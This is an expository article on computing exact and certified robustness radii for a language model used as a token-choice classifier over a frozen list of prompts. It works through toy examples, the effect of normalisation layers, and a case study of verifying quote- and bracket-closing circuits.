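# Certified robustness radii for a language-model classifier over a finite set of prompts: computation, summaries and guarantees

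## What a robustness radius means for a prompt classifier

A classifier's robustness radius at a given input is the size that a change to the input must reach before the classifier's answer can change. The idea grew out of work on image recognition, where researchers found that pixel changes too small for a person to see could flip the predicted label. A language model can have robustness radii too, if its output is limited to a choice among a few options. Each prompt has its own radius, and for some models one can compute the exact radius of every prompt in a finite list.

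### From a language model to a classifier

A language model takes a text, the prompt, and predicts what comes next. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single letters, as *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025) explains. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this computation as a residual stream, in which each position in the prompt has a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The final residual is the vector at the last position after the last layer. Each position has access only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole prompt. The scores computed there determine the next token, as *Language-Switching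 Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes.

Those scores are the logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. Every token has an unembedding vector, a fixed list of weights, and the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the final residual (plus a constant, in some models). Before this multiplication, most models normalise the final residual, typically by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the readout as softmax(W·LN(h)), where h is the final residual, LN the normalisation, W the matrix of unembedding vectors and softmax the function that turns logits into probabilities. The division makes the step from final residual to logit nonlinear, which complicates computing an exact radius.

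A language model can act as a classifier if we compare only the logits of the few tokens relevant to a question, out of the tens of thousands in its vocabulary. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) compiled 20 small Python tasks in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, each a choice between two continuations. In one task, the prompt breaks off inside a string, and the model has to close it with a single or double quote. The two versions of the prompt differ only in the opening quote. Choosing the closing quote with the higher logit makes the model a two-class classifier. *BTZSC* (2026), a text classification benchmark, applies the same method to any number of labels, each represented by a single-character token.

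The tokens in the running are the candidate tokens. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, who verified a quote-closing circuit over 1,280 prompts, writes T for the set of them and calls the winner the projected decision:

d(x) = the token t in T with the highest logit on prompt x.

A projected decision depends only on how the model ranks the candidates, so it may not match what the model would write. The model might give a line break a higher logit than either quote, and the projected decision would still be a quote. The two can differ greatly in chat-style models. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that ranking the answer options by first-token probability heavily misrepresents the answers that instruction-tuned models go on to write.

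### The declared domain

Nobody can check a classifier on all possible text. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) puts the number of 20-token sequences over a 32,000-token vocabulary at about 10⁹⁰. Someone making a claim about a classifier can instead write down a finite list of prompts beforehand and limit the claim to that list, called the declared domain, D. The list is frozen, which means that nobody adds or drops a prompt after seeing how the model did. Somani uses hashes, short fingerprints computed from the prompts, to detect any later changes.

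A claim about the finite prompt set D covers only the prompts in D. If a variable name in one of these prompts is made longer, the result is a different prompt, and the claim covers it only if it is also in D.

### Where the change enters and how to measure it

The perturbation interface is the point where a perturbation enters the computation. It can be the prompt text itself, where a change replaces one token with another. *CluCERT* (2025) measures such changes by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two token sequences differ. The interface can also be the embeddings, one step further into the computation. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allows every coordinate of every token's embedding to change at once, each by up to a small amount ε. Somani leaves the prompt and all the layers unchanged and adds a vector η to the final residual.

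For the two continuous interfaces, the size of a change depends on the norm, the rule that turns a vector into a single length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate, so a budget of 0.01 allows every coordinate to move by 0.01 at once. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length. The two can differ greatly in high dimensions. For example, moving every coordinate of a 768-coordinate final residual by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of about 0.28.

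A small continuous change is not equivalent to a small change of wording. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, the ε of 0.001 to 0.002 that they use on pretrained models is 3 to 7 percent of the distance to the nearest swap of one token for another, so a ball of that size contains no other prompt. There is also no fixed conversion between the size of a change at one interface and its size at another. Replacing one token may barely move the final residual or may move it across the decision boundary, and running the model on the new prompt shows which.

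### The radius at one prompt

Suppose the final residual had two coordinates instead of hundreds, and the model had no final normalisation. Let the unembedding vector be (1, 0) for the single quote and (0, 1) for the double quote, so that the two logits are the two coordinates. The margin is the logit of the chosen token minus that of its competitor. For a prompt with final residual (3, 1), the model chooses the single quote with a margin of 3 − 1 = 2.

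The diagonal where the two coordinates are equal divides the plane in two. The classifier chooses the single quote below the diagonal and the double quote above it. The prompt is a dot below the diagonal, at (3, 1). A square growing around the dot first touches the diagonal at (2, 2), when it extends 1 unit from the dot in each direction, so the prompt's ℓ∞ radius is 1. A growing circle touches the diagonal at the same point, but its radius is then √2, or about 1.41, which is the prompt's ℓ2 radius. The prompt and the model are the same in both cases, so the radii differ only because the two norms measure distance differently.

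The exact radius ρ(x) is the size below which no perturbation changes the decision and above which some perturbation does. It is local, so a neighbouring dot on the graph paper has its own radius. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) defines local robustness verification as a proof for one given input and one ball around it. At exactly the radius there is a tie, here at (2, 2), and whether it counts as a change depends on how the classifier breaks ties. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) avoids the question by calling an input ε-robust only if its radius is strictly greater than ε, and Somani's test is strict in the same way.

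When the interface is the prompt text, perturbation sizes are whole numbers of edits. The flip distance is the fewest edits that change the classifier's decision, and the largest safe number of edits is one less.

### Exact values, lower bounds and upper bounds

The radius can be measured directly on a two-dimensional plot, but in a deep network the decision boundary is an irregular surface in a space of hundreds of dimensions. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, recall that deciding robustness exactly is NP-complete even for plain networks of ReLU units (units that pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero). No known method keeps the amount of computation manageable in the worst case as these networks grow, so researchers often compute bounds on the radius instead.

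An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the decision. If it finds one of size s, then s is an upper bound on the radius. Suppose an attack on the toy prompt lowers only the first coordinate and changes the decision at (0.9, 1). That perturbation has size 2.1, so the radius is at most 2.1. The actual radius is less than half that, because a smaller perturbation in a different direction also changes the decision. An attack that finds no such perturbation doesn't give a lower bound, because it may have searched in the wrong directions.

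A proof method gives a certified lower bound on the radius. It typically overestimates how much perturbations of a given size can change the logits, then checks that the winning label would still win even under that overestimate. On the toy prompt, a crude method of this kind might prove that perturbations up to size 0.6 are safe but prove nothing about larger ones. *CNN-Cert* (2018) states formally that the certified bound lies below the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so no perturbation up to the bound changes it. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) bounds the radius from both sides, using projected gradient descent (an attack that follows the slope of the network's scores) for the upper bound and linear programs for the lower bounds. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is the remaining uncertainty about the radius,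 and looseness in either bound could cause it.

*Getting A-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) defines when a stated radius R is sound, complete or exact. It is sound if no perturbation of size up to R changes the decision. It is complete if, for every size greater than R, some perturbation within that size changes the decision. A radius that is both sound and complete is exact. In the toy case, 0.6 is sound but incomplete, 2.1 is complete but unsound, and 1 is exact, provided a tie leaves the single quote in place. Jin and colleagues also recognise a weaker kind of certificate, which is sound only with high probability. Randomised smoothing produces certificates of this kind by adding random noise to the input many times and taking a majority vote.

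"Certified radius" has different meanings in different papers. In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) use it for a lower bound that may be well below the true value, while Somani uses it for the exact value.

"Complete" has a second meaning for verifiers, which are programs that take a classifier, an input and a size ε and try to determine whether the decision is stable up to ε. Brau and colleagues call a verifier complete if it produces a counterexample whenever the answer is no. An incomplete one may return "unknown". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition for such programs, in which each problem fixes a network, a property to prove and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses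 150. The penalty is large because a false guarantee is much worse for users than no guarantee.

An "unknown" result means that the verifier could not complete a proof, not that the model is vulnerable. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* that even complete verifiers leave some questions open under a time limit. Given enough time, a complete verifier can approach the exact radius by bisection. It tests a perturbation size, then tries a larger one if that size is safe or a smaller one if it isn't, halving the remaining interval with each call.

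### Stable and correct

The radius does not depend on whether the classifier's answer is correct. If the toy prompt had opened its string with a double quote, the classifier's single quote would be a mistake, but the radius would still be 1. Brau and colleagues note that if a model is "confidently wrong" at an input, a certificate guarantees only that it stays confidently wrong nearby.

Some definitions of the radius also account for correctness. Zhai and colleagues set the radius to 0 wherever the prediction is wrong. Tjeng and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest input that does not receive the true label, which is 0 if the network already gets the input wrong. This is convenient for a single score, but a 0 could then mean either a wrong answer or a right one exactly on the boundary, and the score no longer shows when a wrong answer is very hard to change. It seems better to report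 correctness and robustness separately. Somani does so, with one property requiring the projected decision to agree with a reference program on every prompt in D, and another requiring the decision to survive perturbation. When both hold, the decision is correct throughout each ball, assuming the reference program is right and the perturbation does not change the right answer. The second assumption is safe for perturbations of the final residual, because they leave the prompt unchanged. It can fail for perturbations of the prompt text, because an edit to the opening quote should change the decision.

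### From one prompt to every prompt in D

The claim for a whole domain puts one more quantifier in front. Write r(x) for the final residual of prompt x and G for the step from a final residual to the projected decision. Somani's robustness property is then:

for every x in D, and for every η with ‖η‖∞ ≤ ε: G(r(x) + η) = G(r(x)).

The first "for every" covers a finite list of prompts, which a computer can check one at a time. The second covers a continuum of perturbations, which testing cannot exhaust, so each prompt needs a proof. At the last layer of a model without final normalisation, a closed formula provides that proof. The whole statement holds exactly when the smallest radius in D is greater than ε, so a single prompt with a radius of ε or less makes it false.

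In machine learning, the test set is ordinarily a sample. Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as a probability over a distribution of inputs, which one can only estimate from a finite test set. With a declared domain of prompts, the list is the entire population, so there is no sampling error, but the results cannot be generalised to prompts outside the list.

A radius claim therefore has to fix five things, and the toy example shows how easily the number moves when one of them slips:

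1. The model, down to its weights. Further training, or the removal of a normalisation layer, can move the boundary.
2. The domain. Adding a prompt to D can lower the smallest radius and can never raise it.
3. The candidate tokens. Give the toy classifier a third candidate with unembedding vector (0, 2). Its logit is 2, the single quote still wins with 3, and yet the ℓ∞ radius drops from 1 to 1/3.
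4. The perturbation interface. The radius of 1 is a distance at the final residual, and it does not translate into a number of safe token edits.
5. The norm. The same dot is 1 from the line in ℓ∞ and 1.41 in ℓ2.

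## The exact radius at the last layer

Nobody has a formula for the distance to the decision boundary for most of a language model, but the last step is an exception. Without a final normalisation, each logit is an affine function of the final residual (a weighted sum plus a constant), so a few lines of algebra give the exact radius of a prompt. Somani computes radii this way.

### Deriving the formula

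Write r for the final residual, u_t for the unembedding vector of token t and b_t for its constant, which is zero in many models. The logit of t is u_t · r + b_t. If y is the projected decision and t a competitor, the margin of y over t is

m_t = (u_y − u_t) · r + (b_y − b_t).

Let w = u_y − u_t. Adding a perturbation η to the residual changes the margin by w · η, for any initial residual.

Suppose no coordinate of η exceeds ε in absolute value. Then each term w_i η_i in the product w · η is at least −ε|w_i|, so w · η is at least −ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of w.

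Setting η_i to −ε where w_i is positive and to +ε where it is negative attains this bound, because it minimizes every term at once. The ℓ∞ ball allows this because it limits each coordinate separately. The smallest margin in the ball is therefore exactly m_t − ε‖w‖₁. When ε is below m_t/‖w‖₁, the margin over competitor t stays positive for every perturbation in the ball, but above that value some perturbation gives t the higher score.

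With several competitors, y keeps the decision as long as it leads all of them, and a single one overtaking it is enough to end that. The exact radius is the smallest of the individual values:

ρ(x) = the minimum, over all competitors t, of m_t / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁.

Each competitor's worst perturbation has its own pattern of signs. These patterns need not agree, because only the competitor with the smallest ratio determines the radius.

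*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) describes the radius geometrically. The residuals for which y has the highest score form a polyhedron, a region with flat faces. On each face, y ties with one competitor for the highest score. The radius is the distance from the prompt's residual to the nearest face.

### When the runner-up is not the threat

Suppose the residual is (1, 0) and there are three candidate tokens whose logits have no constant terms. Their unembedding vectors are (2, 4) for y, (1, 3) for A and (0.5, 0.5) for B. The logits are 2, 1 and 0.5, so the model chooses y. A is the runner-up, with a logit 1 below y's, and B's logit is 1.5 below y's.

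For A, the difference vector is (1, 1), its ℓ1 norm is 2, and the ratio is 1/2 = 0.5. For B, the difference vector is (1.5, 3.5), its ℓ1 norm is 5, and the ratio is 1.5/5 = 0.3. The exact radius is the smaller ratio, 0.3, which comes from B, the token in last place. B starts further behind than A, but a perturbation of a given size can reduce its gap by two and a half times as much.

Both entries of B's difference vector are positive, so the worst perturbation lowers both coordinates. At size 0.3 it is (−0.3, −0.3), which moves the residual to (0.7, −0.3). The logit of y is then 1.4 − 1.2 = 0.2 and that of B is 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2, a tie, while A's has dropped to −0.2. At (−0.5, −0.5), A ties with y at −1, but B's logit is 0, so the prediction has already changed to B. Checking only the runner-up, A, would give a radius of 0.5, which is unsound.

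Subtracting the vectors before taking the norm also matters, because bounding each logit separately gives a smaller radius. The logit of y can fall by at most 6ε and that of A can rise by at most 4ε, so separate bounds prove safety only up to 1/10 = 0.1. These two changes cannot happen together, because the vectors of y and A point in similar directions and a perturbation that lowers y's logit by 6ε also lowers A's.

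Brau and colleagues present a more general certificate for any classifier with a known Lipschitz constant (the largest factor by which it can magnify a change). For ℓ∞ perturbations, the certificate is the runner-up's margin divided by twice the constant. The constant here is 6, so the certificate is 1/12, or about 0.083. This is looser still, but the method also applies to whole networks, where no exact formula exists.

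### Ties and infinite radii

Somani's strict test certifies every perturbation size below ρ but not ρ itself, where the binding competitor ties with y. The smallest perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compute for their attack also ends at a tie, on the decision boundary, so they lengthen it by 2 percent to make sure that the label changes.

If two candidate tokens have identical unembedding vectors, their difference vector is zero, so no perturbation changes the margin between them, and the formula divides by zero. When the margin is positive, Somani assigns the competitor an infinite radius, which removes it from the minimum. The margin can be positive only if the tokens have different constants. Without constants, their logits are always equal, and the tie-breaking rule chooses between them at every residual.

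In a model without constants, the radius against any competitor is at most the largest absolute entry of the residual r, because the perturbation η = −r cancels the residual and sets every logit to zero. In the example above, this upper bound is 1.

### Other norms

The divisor is an ℓ1 norm because the perturbation is confined to an ℓ∞ ball. For an ℓp ball, the divisor is the dual norm of the difference vector, which is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. This follows from Hölder's inequality, |w · η| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖η‖_p, because for every w some nonzero η makes the two sides equal.

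*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) uses this inequality to prove a lower bound on the radius of any classifier with continuously differentiable scores. Linear classifiers attain the bound, and for them it is the formula above, stated without fixing the norm.

The three common norms lead to different worst perturbations. An ℓ∞ budget moves every coordinate by the full amount. An ℓ2 budget is best spent moving straight against w, along the perpendicular to the boundary. An ℓ1 budget, which limits the total of all the movements, does most damage when it all goes into the coordinate where w has its largest absolute entry. In the three-token example the results are:

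| Norm of the perturbation | Divisor | Radius against A | Radius against B | Smallest perturbation that ties y with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 norm of w | 0.5 | 0.3 | (−0.3, −0.3) |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 norm of w | 0.71 | 0.39 | (−0.16, −0.36) |
| ℓ1 | largest absolute entry of w | 1 | 0.43 | (0, −0.43) |

B is the binding competitor in all three rows, but in general the binding competitor can depend on the norm. Suppose two competitors both trail by 1, one with difference vector (1, 1) and the other with (1.8, 0). In the ℓ∞ norm their radii are 0.5 and 0.56, so the first competitor binds. In the ℓ1 norm their radii are 1 and 0.56, so the second binds.

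With 768 coordinates, the ℓ2 radius of a prompt can be from 1 to about 28 times its ℓ∞ radius, depending on how evenly the difference vectors spread over the coordinates. An ℓ∞ radius can look alarmingly small for the same reason. If the signs of η are random, the margin typically moves by only about ε‖w‖₂, because most of the terms cancel. Many perturbations somewhat larger than ρ are therefore harmless, since ρ is determined by the worst one alone. The 2018 paper *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* studies random noise of this kind and uses the same dual exponents for linear classifiers with several classes.

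### Two candidate tokens

A quote-closing classifier has only two candidates, so there is only one competitor and one difference vector. Its sign depends on which quote wins, but its norm does not. Every prompt has the same divisor:

ρ(x) = |m(x)| / ‖u_single − u_double‖₁,

where m(x) is the logit of the single quote minus that of the double quote. Jin and colleagues give the ℓ2 version of this formula for binary linear classifiers in general.

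The radii of such a classifier are its margins divided by a constant, so sorting the prompts by either gives the same order, and the two histograms differ only in the scale of the horizontal axis. Switching from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 changes only the constant. The 1,280 radii that Somani measured therefore provide no information about the prompts' relative robustness beyond what the margins provide.

The division is still needed to compare two models. Doubling every unembedding vector and constant doubles every margin without moving the decision boundary, so the radii stay the same. In a check of this kind in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026), multiplying the logits by a positive number rescaled the margins exactly and preserved every decision tested.

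With three or more candidates, ranking prompts by their lead over the runner-up can even give a different order from ranking them by radius. In the three-token example, a second prompt with residual (1.5, −0.25) has margins of 1.25 over A and 1.375 over B. Its lead over the runner-up is 1.25, larger than the first prompt's lead of 1, but its radius is 1.375/5 = 0.275, smaller than the first prompt's radius of 0.3.

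### RMSNorm

So far the model has had no final normalisation. Model designers tend to choose either RMSNorm or LayerNorm (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025, *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*). Both divide by a number computed from the final residual, so perturbing the residual also changes that number.

RMSNorm divides the residual by s(r), the root mean square of its entries (with a small constant added to prevent division by zero), and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ_i. In its standard form it has neither mean subtraction nor a learnable bias, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) points out. If the unembedding has no constants either, the logit of token t is

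(γ ⊙ u_t) · r / s(r),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The division makes every logit nonlinear, but the decision depends only on which logit is highest, and s(r) is the same positive number for all of them. Dividing every score by it cannot change the ranking, even though a perturbation changes s(r) itself. The boundary between two tokens is still flat, and the formula holds with γ ⊙ u_t in place of u_t:

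ρ(x) = the minimum, over all competitors t, of (γ ⊙ (u_y − u_t)) · r / ‖γ ⊙ (u_y − u_t)‖₁.

Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, call γ ⊙ u_t the effective unembedding vector. They observe that the model's choice depends only on the direction of the residual, not its length.

The residual's length affects the radius. If we add an RMSNorm with all gains equal to 1 to the three-token example, the residuals (1, 0) and (2, 0) give identical logits, ignoring the small constant. But their radii are 0.3 and 0.6, because the longer vector is twice as far from the same boundary. The numerator in the formula is therefore the margin before division by s(r). Someone who has only the final logits must multiply their margin by s(r), which differs from prompt to prompt. Under RMSNorm, even a two-token classifier can have prompts with equal logit margins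 and different radii.

### LayerNorm

Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, breaks LayerNorm down into a linear projection (subtracting the mean), a nonlinear scaling (dividing by the standard deviation σ(r)) and an affine map, which multiplies by the gains γ and adds a learned bias vector β. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fold the gains and the mean subtraction into the unembedding vector. Let a_t be the result, which is γ ⊙ u_t with its own mean subtracted. The logit of t is then

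a_t · r / σ(r) + u_t · β + b_t.

The term u_t · β does not depend on the prompt. *Traveling Words* (2023) describes it as a bias that makes certain tokens more probable.

To find the boundary, subtract the logit of t from that of y. Write a for a_y − a_t and k for the prompt-independent part, (u_y − u_t) · β + b_y − b_t. After multiplying by σ(r), which is positive, y leads t exactly when

a · r + k σ(r) > 0.

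If k is zero, the boundary is flat and the formula holds with ‖a‖₁ as the divisor. Otherwise, the term with the standard deviation σ(r) remains. Since σ(r) is the square root of a sum of squares, the boundary is generally curved, and dividing a margin by a norm no longer gives the distance to it.

A two-coordinate example shows how much this can matter. For simplicity, the normalization here divides by the root mean square instead of the standard deviation, and a = (1, 0). With k = 0, y wins in the half-plane where the first coordinate is positive, and the residual (3, 1) has an ℓ∞ radius of 3. With k = −1, y wins only where the first coordinate is greater than the root mean square. This is the quarter-plane where the first coordinate is greater than the absolute value of the second. The nearest tie is now at (2, 2), so the radius is 1. The new boundary consists of two straight rays in two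 dimensions and is the surface of a round cone in three or more.

An exact radius still exists when the boundary is curved, but finding it takes numerical optimisation. The difficulty depends on the sign of k. If the bias favours y, the residuals on which t wins or ties form a convex set, and finding the nearest point of a convex set is a standard problem. If the bias favours t, the residuals on which y wins form a convex set instead, and finding the nearest point outside it is harder.

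A certified lower bound remains easy to derive. A perturbation of ℓ∞ size ε changes a · r by at most ε‖a‖₁, and it changes σ(r) by at most ε. The competitor therefore cannot catch up while

ε < σ(r) m_t / (‖a‖₁ + |k|),

where m_t is the ordinary logit margin. For k = 0 this is the exact value again. In the two-coordinate case with k = −1, the same argument gives 0.38, which is safe but well short of the true radius of 1.

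With RMSNorm, the boundary stops being flat in the same way if the model has a bias after the normalisation or constants in the unembedding. Finlayson and colleagues describe a learned bias as a common addition, and the logits in Zhang, Qin and Chen's paper include a constant for each token. Anyone applying the closed formula to a model with RMSNorm should first check that both terms are absent, or at least that k is zero for every pair of candidates.

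Another option is to change the model by replacing σ(r) with a fixed number. LayerNorm then becomes an affine map, which one can merge into the unembedding. The biases become constants in the margin, and the original formula is exact. Somani removed the normalisation from a GPT-2-sized model in this way before computing any radii.

### Piecewise-linear normalisers

Other normalisers are piecewise affine and avoid square roots and division. Somani's BandNorm, for example, centres the vector, splits it into positive and negative parts, brings the total size of each part within limits, and recombines them. The input determines which affine piece applies.

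The verifier for BandNorm records which piece the unperturbed prompt falls in, then tries to prove that the whole perturbation ball stays in that piece. If it succeeds, the logits are affine throughout the ball and the verifier can check the decision there. If the ball crosses into another piece, the verifier returns "unknown".

For example, suppose the margin depends on a single number s, and equals 2 + s for s above −0.5 and 1.75 + 0.5s below it. The two pieces meet at −0.5, where both equal 1.5. The decision changes only at s = −3.5, so the radius around s = 0 is 3.5, but a proof confined to the starting piece cannot certify anything beyond 0.5. In Somani's experiments, the result for a BandNorm model was "unknown" at every size tested, although nobody found a perturbation that changed a decision.

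By contrast, RMSNorm without biases is easier to verify than its square root and division suggest, because both cancel when two logits are compared. The verifier has no pieces to track, so it never has to return "unknown". The difficulty of computing an exact radius therefore depends on the shape of the decision boundary after all common factors have cancelled, and a normaliser made of simple operations can have a more complicated boundary than one made of difficult operations.

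### Why earlier layers are harder

A perturbation that enters one layer earlier, or at the embeddings, passes through nonlinear layers before it reaches the logits. A ReLU unit has two affine branches, so a perturbation that can switch n such units may produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. The closed formula can describe the margin within one combination, but an exact radius has to account for all of them.

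Complete solvers do this by systematic search. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for values that satisfy the network's equations, a limit ε on the perturbation and the condition that some competitor at least ties with y. If there are none, ε is safe. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) names Reluplex and Marabou as examples of such solvers for piecewise-linear networks. Mixed-integer programming represents the branch of each unit by a variable that must be 0 or 1, and uses an optimiser to search. Brau and colleagues note that the computation these methods need grows with the number of neurons, and bisection repeats that computation at every step.

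Attention adds a different difficulty because it multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. A perturbation at an earlier layer can change both factors of each product, so the resulting terms are not affine even within a single branch. Somani found that direct encodings of attention circuits remained intractable in the GPT-2-sized model, whose residual has 768 coordinates.

Applying the closed formula to the network's slopes at the prompt can overestimate the radius, because the slopes can change away from the prompt. Suppose a perturbation of size s in the worst direction leaves a margin of 1 − 0.5s − 4 max(0, s − 0.1). The slope at the prompt is −0.5, so the formula gives a radius of 2. But a ReLU unit switches on at s = 0.1, and the margin reaches zero at about s = 0.31. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues recompute the slopes after each step until the label changes. As with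 any attack, the result is only an upper bound on the radius.

Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem gives a lower bound on the radius. It replaces the norm of w with the largest norm of the difference between the two tokens' gradients over a ball around the input. At the last layer this difference is w everywhere, so the bound is exact. Deeper networks require a bound on the norm of this difference over the whole ball. Hein and Andriushchenko derived one for networks with one hidden layer, and they warn that the computation required grows rapidly with more layers.

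A slope measured only at the prompt provides no such guarantee. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* tested a supposed radius, calculated by dividing the margin by an estimate of the model's sensitivity. Of 198 perturbations smaller than this radius, 27 changed the chosen token.

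## A worked case: exact radii for 1,280 prompts

The closed formula requires a model whose last step is affine, and most of the work in Somani's study went into building one. Somani, an independent researcher, published a first version in May 2026 with proofs about a very small model, leaving proofs about a model the size of GPT-2 as the next milestone. Somani reached that milestone in the revision of 28 July 2026 by changing the larger model until one of its circuits was simple enough to verify.

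### The small model

The small model has about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. Somani trained it on two tasks, quote closing and bracket type, until it always chose the right candidate token. In the bracket-type task, the model chooses a square or curly closing bracket to match the opening one. Each task has only 128 possible inputs, so the declared domain contains all of them.

The proofs are about circuits. A model's components form a graph, with an edge wherever one component takes another's output as input. To extract a circuit, Somani keeps some edges and sets the values passed along the others to zero. The remaining components keep their trained weights. In the small model, the quote circuit has three edges and the bracket circuit has six.

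Somani checks four properties of each circuit: robustness, functional equivalence (agreement with a reference program), invariance and edge necessity. The last two concern the circuit's mechanism. Invariance means that prompts get the same decision if they differ only in ways irrelevant to the task, such as the contents of the string. Edge necessity means that cutting any edge changes the decision on at least one prompt, called a witness for that edge. A circuit can have this property without being the smallest one that performs the task.

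The first small model used BandNorm, the piecewise-affine normaliser described above, and both of its circuits passed all four checks, including robustness at ε = 0.01. Somani then retrained the model with the same intended architecture, and the verifier returned "unknown" for robustness on both tasks. Somani tried smaller perturbations, down to 0.001, with the same result each time.

For exactly 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, the verifier could not show that the perturbation ball stayed within one affine piece. Somani suspects that the even split reflects some difference between classes of input, since numerical noise would be unlikely to produce it, but this was a single training run. No perturbation was found that changed a decision.

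A retrained model without normalisation passed at all four sizes tested (0.001, 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01). Removing BandNorm also reduced the solver's encoding from about 113,000 logical assertions per edge to about 66,000, for quote circuits with the same five edges.

### Replacing attention with a program

Attention was the other obstacle, because it multiplies queries by keys. An attention head moves information between positions in the prompt. It scores each position by taking the dot product of a query vector and that position's key vector, turns the scores into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the positions' value vectors.

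One way around this is to verify a substitute for the circuit. Somani had tried this in an earlier project, *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), on quote and bracket circuits from the sparse models of Gao and colleagues. The method trains a small ReLU network to imitate a circuit on a finite set of short token sequences, then searches for a short program that matches the network. A solver either proves that the program and the network agree on every sequence or returns a sequence on which they differ.

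In the Verifiable Transformers study, this method produced a proven program for a bracket-counting task. For quote tracking, a candidate program matched all the examples used to select it, but the solver found a counterexample: an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark. On this three-token sequence, the circuit chose the single quote and the program chose the double quote. No program in the family that Somani searched was equivalent to the circuit. Even a successful proof would not give a radius at the final residual, because the imitation network does not share the language model's residual.

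The alternative is to put the program inside the model. A program head replaces query-key scoring with a fixed rule based on token identities and positions. The matrices that read from the selected positions and write the result into the residual stream are still learned, but they are linear. The prompt determines which positions the rule selects, so no product of unknowns remains.

Installing a program in the small model did not ensure that the model used it. After ordinary further training, the model could do the task again, but it routed the computation around the program. In one such run, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, was only 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, yet the model could still bypass the program. Somani then trained the model so that switching off any replaced head would hurt performance. The replaced heads did become important, but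 part of the mechanism moved to a head further downstream.

A third training objective switched off the heads both singly and together, in the full model and in the circuit. Somani still needed one more round, replacing the new head as well. The resulting quote and bracket circuits contained no query-key products and passed all four checks. The quote circuit needed about 31,000 assertions per edge, but its layout is different, so this figure is only roughly comparable with the earlier ones.

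### Preparing the larger model

Somani trained several GPT-2-sized models on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and measured their loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The ordinary design had a loss of 3.1340. Replacing softmax in the attention heads with sparsemax, a piecewise-linear function that gives many positions a weight of exactly zero, raised the loss to 3.1973. Also replacing GPT-2's usual activation function with LeakyReLU left the loss almost unchanged, at 3.1969. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a small constant, so it has two affine branches.

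With BandNorm in place of LayerNorm, the same design reached a loss of 3.3300, an increase of 0.133. Removing the normalisation after training raised the loss by only 0.0087, to 3.2056. Over 5,000 further training steps, Somani gradually fixed the standard deviation in each of the model's 25 LayerNorms, as described above, at values from about 0.031 in the early layers to about 0.303 near the output. The extra training may have offset some of the increase caused by removal, but hardly enough to explain the fifteenfold difference.

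### Circuits that were almost right

The next step was to extract the model's quote circuit and verify it. An early pilot had 128 rows of test prompts, but these were 16 templates, each repeated eight times. A perfect score would have counted as 128 successes on only 16 distinct tests. Hashing the whole file or freezing the list would not have caught the problem, because both guard against later changes and the repetition was there from the start. The prompts need a separate check for uniqueness.

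Somani then set up a stricter procedure and wrote down its rules in advance. The procedure used a development set to choose a circuit and a separate set of fresh prompts, called the gate, to test it. Nobody could look at the gate until the choice was final, and a gate could not be reused after anyone had viewed it.

Across three generations of these prompt sets, sparse circuits were exact on the prompts used to extract them but failed on one or a few new ones. Even one failure falsifies a claim about every prompt in D, although such accuracy would count as excellent in ordinary machine learning.

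Several bracket circuits failed on just one prompt, close to the decision boundary. Somani had been choosing the sparsest circuit that passed on the development set, which does not favour large margins. For the last generation, Somani chose circuits by largest worst-case margin first and number of edges second. This produced a bracket circuit that was exact on the gate, but it kept all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly narrowed down where the behaviour happens. The quote circuit still missed one prompt, and the rules required the procedure to stop.

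Quote closing and bracket type require the same algorithm, which finds the opening symbol and copies its type. The difference in circuit size therefore does not show that brackets are a harder problem. Somani produced the three-edge quote circuit later and by a different method. He built the mechanism instead of looking for it because, according to the paper, "at scale, we find we must build the object we can verify".

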